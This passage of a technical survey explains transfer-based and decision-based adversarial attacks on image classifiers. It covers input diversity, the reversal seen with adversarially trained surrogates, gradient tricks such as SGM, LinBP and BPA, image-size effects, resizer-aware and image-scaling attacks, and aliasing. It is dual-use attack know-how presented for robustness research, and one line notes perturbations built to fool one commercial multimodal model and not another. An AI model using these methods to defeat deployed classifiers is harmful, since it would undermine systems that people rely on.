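Random resizing usually helps an attack fool another network if the surrogate (the network the attack was built on) was trained normally, but it often weakens the attack if the surrogate was adversarially trained. Instead of resizing the image, other methods change how the surrogate passes gradients back through its skip connections, ReLUs and max pooling.

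### Input diversity

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced input diversity (DI). At each step, with probability $p$ (often 0.5), the attack resizes the current image to a random size, pads it randomly with zeros around the edges, and computes the surrogate's gradient through both operations. Otherwise, it uses the plain image. The original version resizes a 299-pixel-wide image to a width of 299 to 329 pixels, then pads it to 330. A common variant shrinks the image by up to 10% and pads it back to its original size.

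Xie and colleagues expected random resizing to help because, among older attacks, the one that fooled the surrogate more often fooled a different network less often. With the classifier Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 15/255, repeated FGSM steps fooled the surrogate on 99.9% of images, compared with 64.6% for a single step. On Inception-v4, repeated steps succeeded on 14.8% of images and a single step on 23.5%. They concluded that many steps overfit the perturbation to the surrogate's particular weights. Randomly altering the training images reduces overfitting when a network learns, so they tried the same remedy on the attack. They also knew that random resizing can serve as a defence because it disrupts many perturbations, and reasoned that a perturbation built to survive resizing should be less fragile.

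DI raised the attack's success rate on Inception-v4 from 14.8% to 35.5%, and from 36.6% to 63.9% when the attack also used momentum. Unlike EOT, it takes one random draw per step and does no explicit averaging.

Resizing (DI) remains a strong method for ordinary surrogates. Wang, Gao and Xu (2026), in *Season*, built eight existing attacks on a ResNet-50 and tested them on eight other networks. Momentum alone fooled the targets on 63.7% of images on average, while DI reached 82.9%, the highest of the eight. On a vision transformer, DI raised success from 29.3% to 53.4%.

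### The Scissors Effect

Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, kept the attack the same and changed the surrogate. Their main ImageNet comparison used two ResNet-50s, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training at a budget of 4/255. They ran momentum FGSM on 1,000 images, with 10 steps of 2/255 and a budget of 16/255. With DI on, every step used a transformed image, and the results are averages over five runs. The four targets, all with ordinary training, were Inception-v3, two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-B), and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B.

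| Target | Ordinary surrogate, no DI | Ordinary surrogate, DI | Adversarially trained surrogate, no DI | Adversarially trained surrogate, DI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 51.9% | 66.5% | 86.0% | 80.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 34.9% | 49.2% | 82.3% | 75.5% |
| Swin-B | 40.9% | 54.1% | 68.6% | 55.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 48.3% | 64.6% | 66.9% | 50.7% |
| Average | 44.0% | 58.6% | 76.0% | 65.7% |

As $p$ rises from 0 to 1, the success rate falls for the adversarially trained surrogate and rises for the other kind. The adversarially trained surrogate still does better with DI on, but its lead shrinks from 32 points to 7.

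These rates include images that the target misclassifies even without an attack. Among images that it classifies correctly, DI raised the rate by 18.0 points for the ordinary surrogate and lowered it by 12.1 points for the other.

Jiang and Chen also varied the strength of the adversarial training while keeping the ResNet-50 architecture. Against Swin-B, on 500 images, the results were:

| Training budget | No DI | DI |
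|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 54.2% |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4% | 82.9% |
| 1/255 | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| 2/255 | 78.4% | 65.9% |
| 4/255 | 62.2% | 51.3% |
| 8/255 | 44.4% | 37.8% |

Without DI, a very small amount of adversarial training more than doubled the surrogate's success. The same amount of training also made DI harmful. Against a vision transformer, DI made no clear difference at the two smallest training budgets and was harmful at 2/255 and above.

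The direction of the effect is better established than its size. In a second test with ten attacks against Swin-B, DI lowered the success rate of all ten when the surrogate was adversarially trained and raised it for nine when the surrogate was ordinary. But this test used a different software library with other default settings, and the changes for momentum FGSM were only −1.7 and +0.2 points, versus −13.1 and +13.2 in the main comparison. The ten attacks also share images and much of their method, so their results are far from independent.

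### Noise and distortion in the gradient

Jiang and Chen explain the split as a trade-off between bias and variance. An ordinary network's gradient changes a lot when the image changes slightly, and averaging over several resized versions removes some of this noise. But resizing also distorts the gradient. An adversarially trained network has a steadier gradient, so averaging helps little and the distortion remains.

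Their mathematical model treats the gradient as a fixed useful direction $\mu$ plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $n$ pixel values. The signal-to-noise ratio is $\rho=\lVert\mu\rVert^2/(n\sigma^2)$. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle by which resizing turns $\mu$, and let $k$ be the factor by which resizing and averaging multiply the noise relative to the signal. The alignment between the attack's direction and $\mu$ is then

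$$A_{\text{plain}}=\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}},\qquad A_{\text{DI}}=\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+k/\rho}} .$$

With $c=0.9$ and $k=0.1$, for example, DI raises the alignment from 0.71 to 0.86 at $\rho=1$ but lowers it from 0.99 to 0.90 at $\rho=37$. These two values of $\rho$ are close to what Jiang and Chen measured for the ordinary and the adversarially trained ResNet-50, respectively. Without noise, the plain gradient is perfectly aligned, so DI can only lower the alignment.

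They then measured the distortion and the variance directly, averaging 20 random draws of DI. The distortion was almost the same for the two networks, at 0.93 and 0.92 times the length of the plain gradient. The variance fell to 0.06 times the plain gradient's for the ordinary ResNet-50 but rose to 1.4 times for the other network. Across 15 surrogates, DI reduced the variance for all six with ordinary training and increased it for eight of the nine with adversarial training.

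This supports the account, but the attack uses only one draw per step. A single draw has 20 times the variance of the average, which is about 1.1 times the plain gradient's variance for the ordinary ResNet-50. Any benefit from averaging must therefore build up over the attack's ten steps.

Other results count against this explanation. The ninth adversarially trained surrogate, a ResNet-50 with a training budget of 8/255, had a noisy gradient that DI made much less variable, yet DI lowered its success by 6.6 points. The linear model, which treats resizing as a fixed linear map applied to the plain gradient, also fits real gradients poorly. Its prediction missed the actual DI gradient by 1.04 to 1.28 times the plain gradient's length. A rule calculated from the model predicted that DI would harm all seven surrogates in a new test, but was right about only two. Jiang and Chen present the mechanism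 as a candidate explanation and say the mathematics proves only that such a reversal is possible.

A simpler rule did better. It compares the gradient at an image with the gradients at slightly perturbed copies, and turns DI off if their average cosine similarity exceeds 0.92. The rule correctly indicated whether DI would help or hurt for all seven new ImageNet surrogates. It was right in 21 of 27 cases across three datasets, as often as checking whether the surrogate had adversarial training.

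### Resizing or shifting?

DI both resizes the image and shifts it, because the padding puts it in a random position. Jiang and Chen separated the two by testing each alone. They used enlargement for this, since a shrunken image needs padding and its position can't be varied independently. The average success rates were:

| Transformation | Ordinary surrogates | Adversarially trained surrogates |
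|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 73.5% |
| Resizing only | 53.0% | 64.0% |
| Shifting only | 57.1% | 71.4% |
| Both | 60.2% | 61.5% |

Resizing hurt the attack about four times as much as shifting did when the surrogate was adversarially trained. Both helped with ordinary surrogates, but shifting helped about twice as much. Much of the benefit attackers get from "random resizing" therefore comes from moving the image.

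The type of interpolation affects how much harm resizing does. With DI applied at every step, success changed by the following number of percentage points, averaged over the four ImageNet targets:

| Interpolation | Ordinary surrogate | Adversarially trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Bicubic | +13.3 | −5.1 |
| Bilinear | +14.9 | −10.4 |
| Antialiased | +15.2 | −11.0 |

Bilinear interpolation blurs fine detail, and its backward pass blurs the gradient in the same way. Bicubic interpolation preserves more detail and did about half as much harm. Jiang and Chen take this as evidence that blurring causes the damage to the gradient.

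Gaps in the gradient are an unlikely cause, because DI shrinks the image so little. At 10% shrinkage, every source pixel still contributes to the result, and the transpose of bilinear shrinking turns a constant incoming gradient into values between 0.89 and 1 along a row. This leaves antialiasing almost nothing to correct, which is consistent with its small effect here.

### What this means for measuring robustness

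Leaving DI on can make a target look more robust than it is. Suppose an evaluator attacks ConvNeXt-B from the adversarially trained ResNet-50. With DI on, the attack succeeds on 50.7% of images, so the evaluator reports 49.3% robust accuracy. With DI off, robust accuracy is 33.1%. The target is the same in both tests, so the 16-point difference comes entirely from the weaker attack. Gradient masking by the target can't explain the difference, because the attack never uses the target's gradient. The evaluator can avoid this error by running the attack both ways and counting an image as robust only if both attacks fail on it.

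It is less certain how often this error affects tests of defended networks, because the four ImageNet targets had no defence. On CIFAR-10, DI made attacks from one adversarially trained surrogate 6.8 points less successful against an ordinary VGG-16, but no less successful against an adversarially trained target. On CIFAR-100, where every target had adversarial training, the effect was between −0.1 and +1.5 points for all seven surrogates, and the pattern of opposite signs disappeared. Jiang and Chen can't tell whether the targets or the small 32×32 images explain this. They also limit their conclusions to surrogates with L∞ adversarial training.

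### Favouring skip connections

DI changes the surrogate's gradient by changing the image. The skip gradient method (SGM) changes the backward pass instead. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, start from the structure of a ResNet block, which outputs $z_i=z_{i-1}+f_i(z_{i-1})$, where $f_i$ stands for the block's convolutions. A gradient can return through the skip connection or through $f_i$. SGM multiplies the second route by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

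$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{i-1}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\left(1+\gamma\,\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_{i-1}}\right).$$

The reductions multiply across blocks, so with $\gamma=0.5$, a route through the convolutions of three blocks counts for an eighth as much as one that uses only skip connections. Wu and colleagues believe that the skip connections carry more low-level information, which different networks share. The attacker can't drop the convolutions altogether, because too little information about the image would remain.

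With a budget of 16/255 and Inception-v3 as the target, SGM raised the success rate of 10-step PGD from 26.6% to 44.8% when the surrogate was ResNet-152, and from 36.0% to 65.5% when it was DenseNet-201, which has about 30 times as many skip connections. Adding SGM to DI raised the success rate from 61.8% to 82.7% for attacks built on DenseNet-201 and tested against SENet, a 154-layer network.

Wu and colleagues call this a security weakness of skip connections. Their experiments show that networks with skip connections make good surrogates, but not that these networks are easy targets.

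The idea behind SGM also works without skip connections. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, extended SGM to transformers and to Inception networks, whose blocks contain parallel routes with different numbers of layers. In Inception networks, the method weakens the gradient more on the longer routes. They tested the extended method with 35 attacks and report better transfer in almost all cases. Route length may therefore matter more than the skip connection itself.

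### Letting more gradient through ReLU and max pooling

*Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2020) introduces linear backpropagation (LinBP), which runs the network normally on the forward pass. On the backward pass, it ignores the ReLUs from a chosen layer onwards, which would normally block the gradient at negative inputs. The idea follows Goodfellow and colleagues' suggestion that perturbations transfer because networks behave almost linearly. Guo and colleagues first tried removing ReLUs from the network, but that reduced its accuracy and required retraining. In networks with skip connections, LinBP also scales down the gradient from the convolutions so that it doesn't outweigh the gradient from the skip connection.

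On CIFAR-10, with a VGG-19 surrogate and a budget of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, LinBP raised the average success rate of repeated FGSM on five other networks from 51.5% to 78.4%. It also helped against the VGG-19 itself, but only when FGSM took a single large step, which fooled the network on 66.7% of images with the exact gradient and 92.5% with LinBP's. With many steps, both versions succeeded on practically every image.

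Backward propagation attack (BPA) softens the gradient rule for ReLU and also changes the one for max pooling. In *Rethinking the Backward Propagation for Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Tong and He (2023) argue that the zeros both layers put in the gradient discard information that would help on other networks. In their tests on a ResNet-50, randomly setting more of the gradient to zero between two stages made transfer worse. Replacing zeros in the max-pooling derivative with ones improved transfer, most when about 30% were replaced. For ReLU, replacing all the zeros worked best, which amounts to LinBP.

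BPA chooses the replacement values according to the size of the inputs. For ReLU it uses the derivative of a smooth function called SiLU,

$$\sigma(z)\,\big(1+z\,(1-\sigma(z))\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

which is 0.26 at $z=-0.5$ and 0.74 at $z=0.5$, where the true derivatives are 0 and 1. For max pooling, it divides the gradient within each window in proportion to $e^{tz}$, where $t$ controls the smoothness. In the earlier example of a window holding 7, 6, 5 and 3, BPA with $t=1$ gives the four values 66%, 24%, 9% and 1% of the gradient, so the 6 changes from the first step.

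### How the three methods compare

The BPA study tested all three on the same ResNet-50 surrogate and nine targets, three of them adversarially trained. Besides PGD and momentum FGSM, its base attacks included VMI-FGSM, which steadies the gradient using nearby images, and SSA, which randomly alters the image's frequencies. Averaging the published success rates over the nine targets gives:

| Base attack | Exact gradient | SGM | LinBP | BPA |
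|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 17.6% | 26.3% | 29.3% | 37.1% |
| Momentum FGSM | 26.9% | 34.8% | 35.8% | 47.0% |
| VMI-FGSM | 41.2% | 48.5% | 45.2% | 53.5% |
| SSA | 33.3% | 41.8% | 44.2% | 46.5% |

BPA was best with every base attack, but its lead over LinBP shrank from 7.8 points with PGD to 2.3 with SSA. The ranking of SGM and LinBP depended on the base attack. BPA's developers ran the comparison and used only one surrogate.

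More recent work combines the three with other attacks. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) added each to several attacks on a network's intermediate features. Its own attack, SAFER, beat the best alternative by an average of 2.1 points with SGM, 0.7 with LinBP and 2.4 with BPA. Those margins compare the feature attacks with one another, so they don't show which backward pass is best. The 2026 *Season* comparison, in which DI did so well, describes SGM and LinBP as heuristics tied to particular networks and gives no results for them.

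The SGM, LinBP and BPA experiments used normally trained surrogates. DI also improved attacks built on such surrogates, but Jiang and Chen found that it weakened attacks built on adversarially trained ones. An evaluator who uses an adversarially trained surrogate should therefore also run the attack with the exact gradient.

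## Does the size of the input image change how easily a network is attacked?

A network that takes larger images is easier to attack if the attacker may change every pixel by as much as before, but not necessarily if the attacker may change only a small image that the network then enlarges. Two studies that appear to contradict each other differ mainly in which image the attacker may change.

### Why more pixels should make attacks easier

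To first order, an L∞ attack with budget $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by $\varepsilon$ times the L1 norm of the input gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that in a network with random weights, this norm grows with the square root of $d$, the number of values in the image, largely regardless of the architecture.

The simplest example is a single neuron connected to every pixel. The usual initialization gives its $d$ weights a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$ to keep the size of its output steady as $d$ changes. An attacker who moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by about $d\times\varepsilon/\sqrt d=\varepsilon\sqrt d$.

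The proof for deep networks needs five assumptions:

- A ReLU follows each neuron and blocks it half the time, regardless of the weights.
- The neurons form layers, and no path through the network visits a layer twice.
- The weights into a neuron with $n$ inputs have mean 0 and variance $2/n$.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and weights into the same neuron are uncorrelated.
- Every pixel reaches the output through the same mix of neurons. Convolutional networks nearly satisfy this, except at the edges of the image.

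The derivation then goes as follows:

1. The derivative of a logit with respect to a pixel is a sum over all the active paths between them. Each path contributes the product of its weights.
2. In the average square of this sum, the cross terms between different paths vanish.
3. Each neuron on a path contributes $2/n$ from the variance of its weight and $1/2$ from its ReLU, which makes $1/n$.
4. Imagine a random walk from the logit back to the image that picks one of each neuron's inputs with equal probability. The product of the $1/n$ terms is the probability of taking a particular path. The walk must end at some pixel, so these probabilities add up to 1.
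5. The expected squared L2 norm of the gradient is therefore 1. Divided equally among $d$ pixel values, this gives entries of typical size $1/\sqrt d$ and an L1 norm of about $\sqrt d$.

Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the input dimension $d$, so an L∞ attack with the same budget can raise the loss twice as much. Under a fixed L2 budget, image size would make no difference, because the gradient's L2 norm stays the same. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues let the L2 budget grow with $\sqrt d$ to keep the average change per pixel constant, so the increase in loss again grows with $\sqrt d$. Their theorem does not cover skip connections, and its assumptions no longer hold after training.

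To test this on trained networks, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, which added no information. They trained separate CNNs for each size, all with the same number of weights, and let PGD change each pixel by up to 0.08% of the brightness range. Clean accuracy did not depend on size, but the gradient's L1 norm grew with $\sqrt d$ as predicted, and vulnerability rose too. Adversarial training weakened this growth and eventually stopped it, but by then clean accuracy had started to fall.

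Real photographs contain more detail at higher resolution, so shrinking them to make attacks harder also discards information. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested networks on 12 classes of ImageNet photographs and found that vulnerability again grew with image size. However, adversarially trained networks achieved a better balance of accuracy and robustness on the 256-pixel photographs than on smaller copies.

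Later experiments also found that networks are easier to attack at higher resolutions, but the cause is unsettled. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) attributes the trend to the gap between the number of pixels and the much smaller number of ways in which real images vary. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained 192 networks on photographs shrunk to between 64 and 400 pixels a side. The mean squared change per pixel needed to fool a network on 90% of images fell as resolution rose. The researchers did not determine whether the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or the design of the networks is responsible. One of their four architectures always resized its input to 224×224 and still showed the trend, so the number of network inputs cannot be the whole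 explanation.

### Why larger feature maps can make attacks harder

Xu, Zhang and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers* (2022). They enlarged the feature maps of a ResNet-18, either by enlarging the image as it enters the network or by removing a stride. The standard version for CIFAR-10 uses strides of 1, 2, 2 and 2 in its four stages and ends with 4×4 feature maps, each of which a final pooling layer reduces to one number.

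They trained each network adversarially with TRADES and tested it with 20-step PGD at a budget of 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack:

| Strides | Final map | Final average pooling | Final max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-2-2-2 | 2×2 | 78.53% / 49.05% | 79.36% / 47.30% |
| 1-2-2-2 | 4×4 | 82.56% / 53.50% | 81.49% / 53.29% |
| 1-1-2-2 | 8×8 | 84.13% / 55.37% | 81.12% / 52.87% |
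| 1-1-1-2 | 16×16 | 82.65% / 54.96% | 78.59% / 50.17% |

Some of the improvement comes from better clean accuracy. Dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy largely removes this effect. With average pooling, the ratio rises at every step, from 62% to 66%. With max pooling, it peaks at 65% for 4×4 maps and falls to 64% for the largest maps.

Doubling the image's width and height by copying pixels raised the share of predictions that survived the attack from 55.67% to 57.11%, the same as with the 1-1-2-2 strides. Bilinear interpolation gave 56.52%, and a learned transposed convolution gave 56.73%. Tripling the size brought almost no gain over the original size.

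The stride change also raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack, by 0.7 to 1.7 points for seven of eight adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10. The eighth, FAT, overfitted and lost 0.6 points, though it gained slightly when training stopped early. AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain these gains.

Xu and colleagues' mathematical argument is weaker than their experiments. Suppose that random noise changes each of the $HW$ values in a feature map independently, with mean zero and within a range of width $r$. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the chance that their average changes by $\gamma$ or more:

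$$P\big(|\text{average change}|\ge\gamma\big)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2HW\gamma^2}{r^2}\right).$$

With $r=1$ and $\gamma=0.2$, the bound is 56% for a 4×4 map and 1.2% for an 8×8 map. But the bound assumes independent changes, and an attacker's changes are not independent. If the attacker can push every value in the same direction, averaging cancels none of the change, however large the map is.

Their bound for max pooling is $r\sqrt{\log\sqrt{2HW}}\,/\gamma$, which grows with the size of the map. For any map with at least four values, it exceeds 1 for every change the noise could produce, so it does not restrict the probability. The evidence against max pooling before the classifier therefore comes from the experiments.

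### Which image does the budget apply to?

The attacker in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments changed the enlarged image. Xu and colleagues treat the enlargement as part of the network, so their attack budget evidently applies to the original 32×32 image. The budget certainly applies to the original image when they change the stride, because the image stays the same size.

For example, suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 and an attacker can change it by at most 4 levels. The network copies the pixel into a 2×2 block, and the loss changes by 0.03, −0.01, 0.02 and −0.02 per brightness level at the four copies.

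| The attacker changes | The network's first convolution receives | Rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The small image | 104, 104, 104, 104 | 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 |
| The enlarged image | 104, 96, 104, 96 | 4 × 0.08 = 0.32 |

When an image is enlarged by copying each pixel into a 2×2 block, an attacker who changes the small image has to move all four copies of a pixel together, so their gradients partly cancel, while an attacker who changes the enlarged image can move each copy in its own best direction. Any L∞ perturbation of the small image can also be made on the enlarged one at the same budget, so the best attack on the enlarged image is never weaker. This also holds for bilinear enlargement, because it only averages pixels, but not necessarily for a learned transposed convolution.

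Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' assumptions give the typical size of this difference. Suppose the network enlarges each side by a factor $k$, and the small image has $d$ values:

| | Attack on the small image | Attack on the enlarged image |
|---|---|---|
| Values the attacker controls | $d$ | $k^2d$ |
| Typical gradient entry | $1/\sqrt d$ | $1/(k\sqrt d)$ |
| L1 norm of the gradient | $\sqrt d$ | $k\sqrt d$ |

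The gradient at each pixel of the small image is the sum of the gradients at its $k^2$ copies in the enlarged image. The signs of these gradients are uncorrelated, so the sum is only about $k$ times as large as each one. At initialization, enlarging the image therefore does not help an attacker who can change only the small image. All of the predicted growth in vulnerability comes from perturbations with finer detail than the original pixels.

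Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that average pooling divides the gradient by the square root of the number of values averaged. Going from 4×4 to 8×8 maps before the final average should therefore halve the input gradient at initialization, which is consistent with the direction of Xu and colleagues' result. The measured gain of one or two points is far smaller than this would suggest, but the theorem does not cover the skip connections in a ResNet, and training can undo much of the effect.

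The apparent conflict therefore mostly disappears. This could be checked directly by attacking one of Xu and colleagues' networks with a built-in enlargement, once on the small image and once on the enlarged one, with the same L∞ budget. Adversarial training prepared the network only for perturbations of the small image, so the fine patterns possible on the enlarged one might do even more damage than the calculation predicts.

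### When the system shrinks a photograph first

Most photographs are larger than a classifier's input, so a deployed system shrinks them first. An attacker who changes the original photograph needs a perturbation that still fools the classifier after the photograph is shrunk.

Under an L∞ budget, the photograph's extra pixels give the attacker no advantage if the resizer averages them. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* that a resizer without negative weights never increases the largest change to any pixel. When the resizer averages whole blocks, the attacker can reach this limit by computing the best perturbation at the model's resolution and copying each value across the matching block. The attacker falls short only at pixels too close to black or white to change by the full budget.

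A perturbation computed without accounting for the resizer can lose most of its strength. If it resembles random noise, shrinking each side by a factor $s$ leaves $1/s^2$ of its mean squared size, or 6% for $s=4$. Computing the gradient through the resizer avoids this loss. With block averaging, every pixel in a block receives the same gradient, so the sign step changes them all by the same amount and averaging preserves the change.

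But the attacker may not know the factor by which the image will be shrunk. Guo and colleagues studied this problem using perturbations, with a budget of 4/255, that protect photographs by making AI edits fail. They scored protection by how different the edited picture looked from an edit of the unprotected photograph. An existing method, which computes its perturbation at about one megapixel, scored 0.189 when the editor shrank each side by a factor of 2 but only 0.077 at a factor of 8. Their own method, which focuses on whichever factor currently gives the weakest protection, scored 0.463 and 0.466 at the same two factors. EOT with the same loss, which averages over the factors, fell to 0.382 at a factor of 8. These experiments used image editors rather than classifiers, but resizing weakens a perturbation in the same way.

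### Attackers who see only the answer

Ignoring the resizer is especially costly for decision-based attacks, which send images to a system and see only the class it returns. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured the average L2 length of the perturbations that such attacks needed to fool a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. For HopSkipJump, one of the strongest, the results were:

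| Preprocessing | Attack ignores it | Attack accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Cropping, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour, 1,024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bilinear, 1,024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Bicubic, 1,024 to 224 | 20.6 | 4.5 |

The nearest-neighbour resizer reads only one pixel in 21, so when an attack spreads its changes evenly, most of them have no effect. Its perturbation has to be $\sqrt{21}\approx4.6$ times as long, which explains the result, since 4.6 times 3.6 is about 16.5. More queries did not remove the difference, because progress levelled off after about 10,000 queries.

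To account for resizing, Sitawarin and colleagues run the attack on an image that already has the model's input size, which the resizer leaves unchanged. They then calculate the smallest change to the original photograph that produces the same result after shrinking. If $M$ is the resizer's matrix, $x_m$ the shrunken image and $x_m'$ its adversarial version, that change is

$$\delta=M^{+}(x_m'-x_m),$$

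where $M^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the shortest solution. With bilinear resizing, each output depends on four source pixels, and the shortest change is one to two times as long as it would be for a single pixel. Averaged over the pixel positions in this case, the factor is about 1.6, which is close to the measured increase from 3.6 to 6.0.

The attacker must first identify the resizer. Sitawarin and colleagues did this by making pairs of images that a given resizer would turn into the same picture, then checking whether the system gave the same answer for both. This took 632 queries on average when the input size could be anything from 200 to 800 pixels, and about 49 when they considered only common settings.

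Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, report that resizing images before they reach a model can make the system easier to attack than the model alone. With 10,000 queries against a ResNet-50, the HopSkipJump attack needed a median perturbation of 1.78 without a resizer. When the system first shrank images from 672 to 224 pixels, the same attack needed 1.42, or 0.45 if its random changes were chosen to survive the shrinking.

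This seems to contradict Sitawarin and colleagues, who found that accounting for the resizer only restored the attack's original strength. Much of the difference comes from the unit used to measure L2 length. Gao and colleagues divide the length by the shrinking factor of 3, because the photograph has nine times as many pixels as the shrunken one. Without that division, the 0.45 becomes 1.35, much closer to 1.78. Gao and colleagues also note that the benefit appears in L2 but not in L∞, which is consistent with the limit that Guo and colleagues later proved.

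One experiment shows how preprocessing can appear to defend a network by masking its gradient. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, raised the required perturbation to 6.01. When the attack calculated gradients using a trimmed, weighted average in place of the median, the figure fell to 1.24, below that for the undefended model. A filter that picks a random neighbouring pixel did remove the attacker's advantage, because on average it makes the resizer weigh all pixels equally.

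*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) notes that many studies of transfer attacks feed perturbed images straight into the target model, without its usual resizing and cropping. The attacks did worse when the evaluation included these steps, so omitting them can make a deployed system look more vulnerable than it is. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) found that the commercial models GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 resize images differently, and used this difference to design perturbations that target one model but not the other.

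An image-scaling attack alters a photograph so that a different picture appears when software shrinks it. The attack exploits the resizer and needs no weakness in the classifier, which may label the hidden picture correctly. *Adversarial Preprocessing* traces the problem to the way resizers combine downsampling with convolution. According to *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, TensorFlow and OpenCV were vulnerable by default in 2020, while scikit-image had antialiasing on by default. Antialiasing averages neighbouring pixels, which makes it much harder to hide a second picture. An ordinary adversarial perturbation can still survive the averaging if neighbouring pixels change together.

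## Does downsampling without aliasing make a classifier more robust?

Removing aliasing from the downsampling layers does little to make a classifier more robust under ordinary training. It can help a great deal when the network trains on FGSM examples, mainly because it makes this training less likely to collapse.

### The aliasing hypothesis

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, propose that attacks work partly by exploiting aliasing. They illustrate this with a toy one-layer system that subtracts the right-hand neighbour from each pixel and then keeps every second result in each direction. On a clean photograph, the output is a map of vertical edges, close to zero wherever the image is smooth.

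The attacker picks a second picture $t$, with values between 0 and 1, and adds

$$\delta_{r,c}=\varepsilon\,(-1)^{r+c}\,t_{r,c}$$

to the pixel in row $r$ and column $c$. This is a fine checkerboard whose strength follows $t$. With $\varepsilon=16/255$ it is hard to see, because the lighter and darker pixels average out. But neighbouring pixels have moved in opposite directions, so the subtraction adds their changes together and gives about $\pm2\varepsilon t$. The layer keeps only results from even rows and columns, where the sign is always positive. The picture $t$ therefore appears in the output. Pixels in the odd rows have no influence on the output at all, so the attacker can use them freely to hide the pattern.

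The stride turns a fine texture into a smooth picture, which later layers may treat as real content, but it does not amplify the change. Without the stride, each result would still change by $2\varepsilon t$, but with a sign that alternates from pixel to pixel. If the layer averaged each 2×2 block before skipping, the checkerboard would almost cancel.

The toy system shows that an attacker can use aliasing, but it does not show that attacks on real networks depend on it. Many real perturbations contain high frequencies, but this is weak evidence for such dependence because the high frequencies could have another cause. Caro, Ju and colleagues attribute them to small kernels applied at every position in *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (2024), as the same team had argued in 2020.

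### Do robust networks alias less?

Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2022), in *Aliasing and adversarial robust generalization of CNNs*, devised a measure of aliasing for strided convolutions. They run the convolution without its stride, take the Fourier transform of each feature map and delete the frequencies that a half-size grid cannot hold. This gives the spectrum $A_k$ that feature map $k$ would have without aliasing. They then run the layer normally, with its stride, and compute the actual spectrum $B_k$. The measure is the average difference over all $K$ feature maps:

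$$AM=\frac1K\sum_{k}\lVert A_k-B_k\rVert_1 .$$

The measure differs for the two eight-pixel cosines that both became 1, 0, −1, 0 when a layer dropped every second pixel. For the one-cycle wave, the strided layer's spectrum matches the spectrum without aliasing, so the measure is 0. The measure is 1 for the three-cycle wave because the spectrum without aliasing is empty, but the strided layer still outputs 1, 0, −1, 0.

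They applied the measure to Wide ResNet and PreAct-ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10 from RobustBench. A PreAct-ResNet-18 is a ResNet-18 with the operations inside each block in a different order. Adversarially trained models had much less aliasing than ordinary ones, but *Multifaceted Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Novel Fourier Modules* (Grabinski, 2025) found no significant difference in the last stage of the PreAct-ResNet-18.

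This correlation cannot establish that aliasing makes networks vulnerable. The comparison included only three ordinarily trained networks, two Wide ResNets and one PreAct-ResNet-18, all with zero robust accuracy, so it mostly contrasts two groups of networks that were trained differently. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training also shifts a network's sensitivity towards low frequencies. That alone would leave less high-frequency content to alias, so training could cause both the robustness and the lower aliasing. The aliasing measure is also not divided by the strength of the signal, so halving all of a network's feature values would halve its score without changing how it samples.

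Among adversarially trained networks, aliasing is only loosely related to robustness. In Grabinski's thesis, one PreAct-ResNet-18 trained on PGD examples had an aliasing score of 6.30 and 56.37% accuracy under PGD. Another, trained with a different recipe, had a lower aliasing score of 3.99 but only 46.70% accuracy. In a test on MNIST handwritten digits, small FGSM-trained networks had the most aliasing with average pooling (16.75, compared with 9.15 with strided convolution), but robust accuracy was about the same (56% and 55%). Those accuracies varied by more than 35 points between training runs, so the test is weak evidence either way.

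A network can be vulnerable without aliasing. On MNIST, Grabinski also trained a fully connected network, which has no strided sampling, with about as many weights as the convolutional one. With ordinary training, both networks had a robust accuracy of 0%. At smaller perturbation budgets the convolutional network was more robust, and the order reversed at a budget of about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

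To find out whether aliasing matters, one has to change the downsampling itself and retrain.

### Blur pooling, FLC pooling and ASAP

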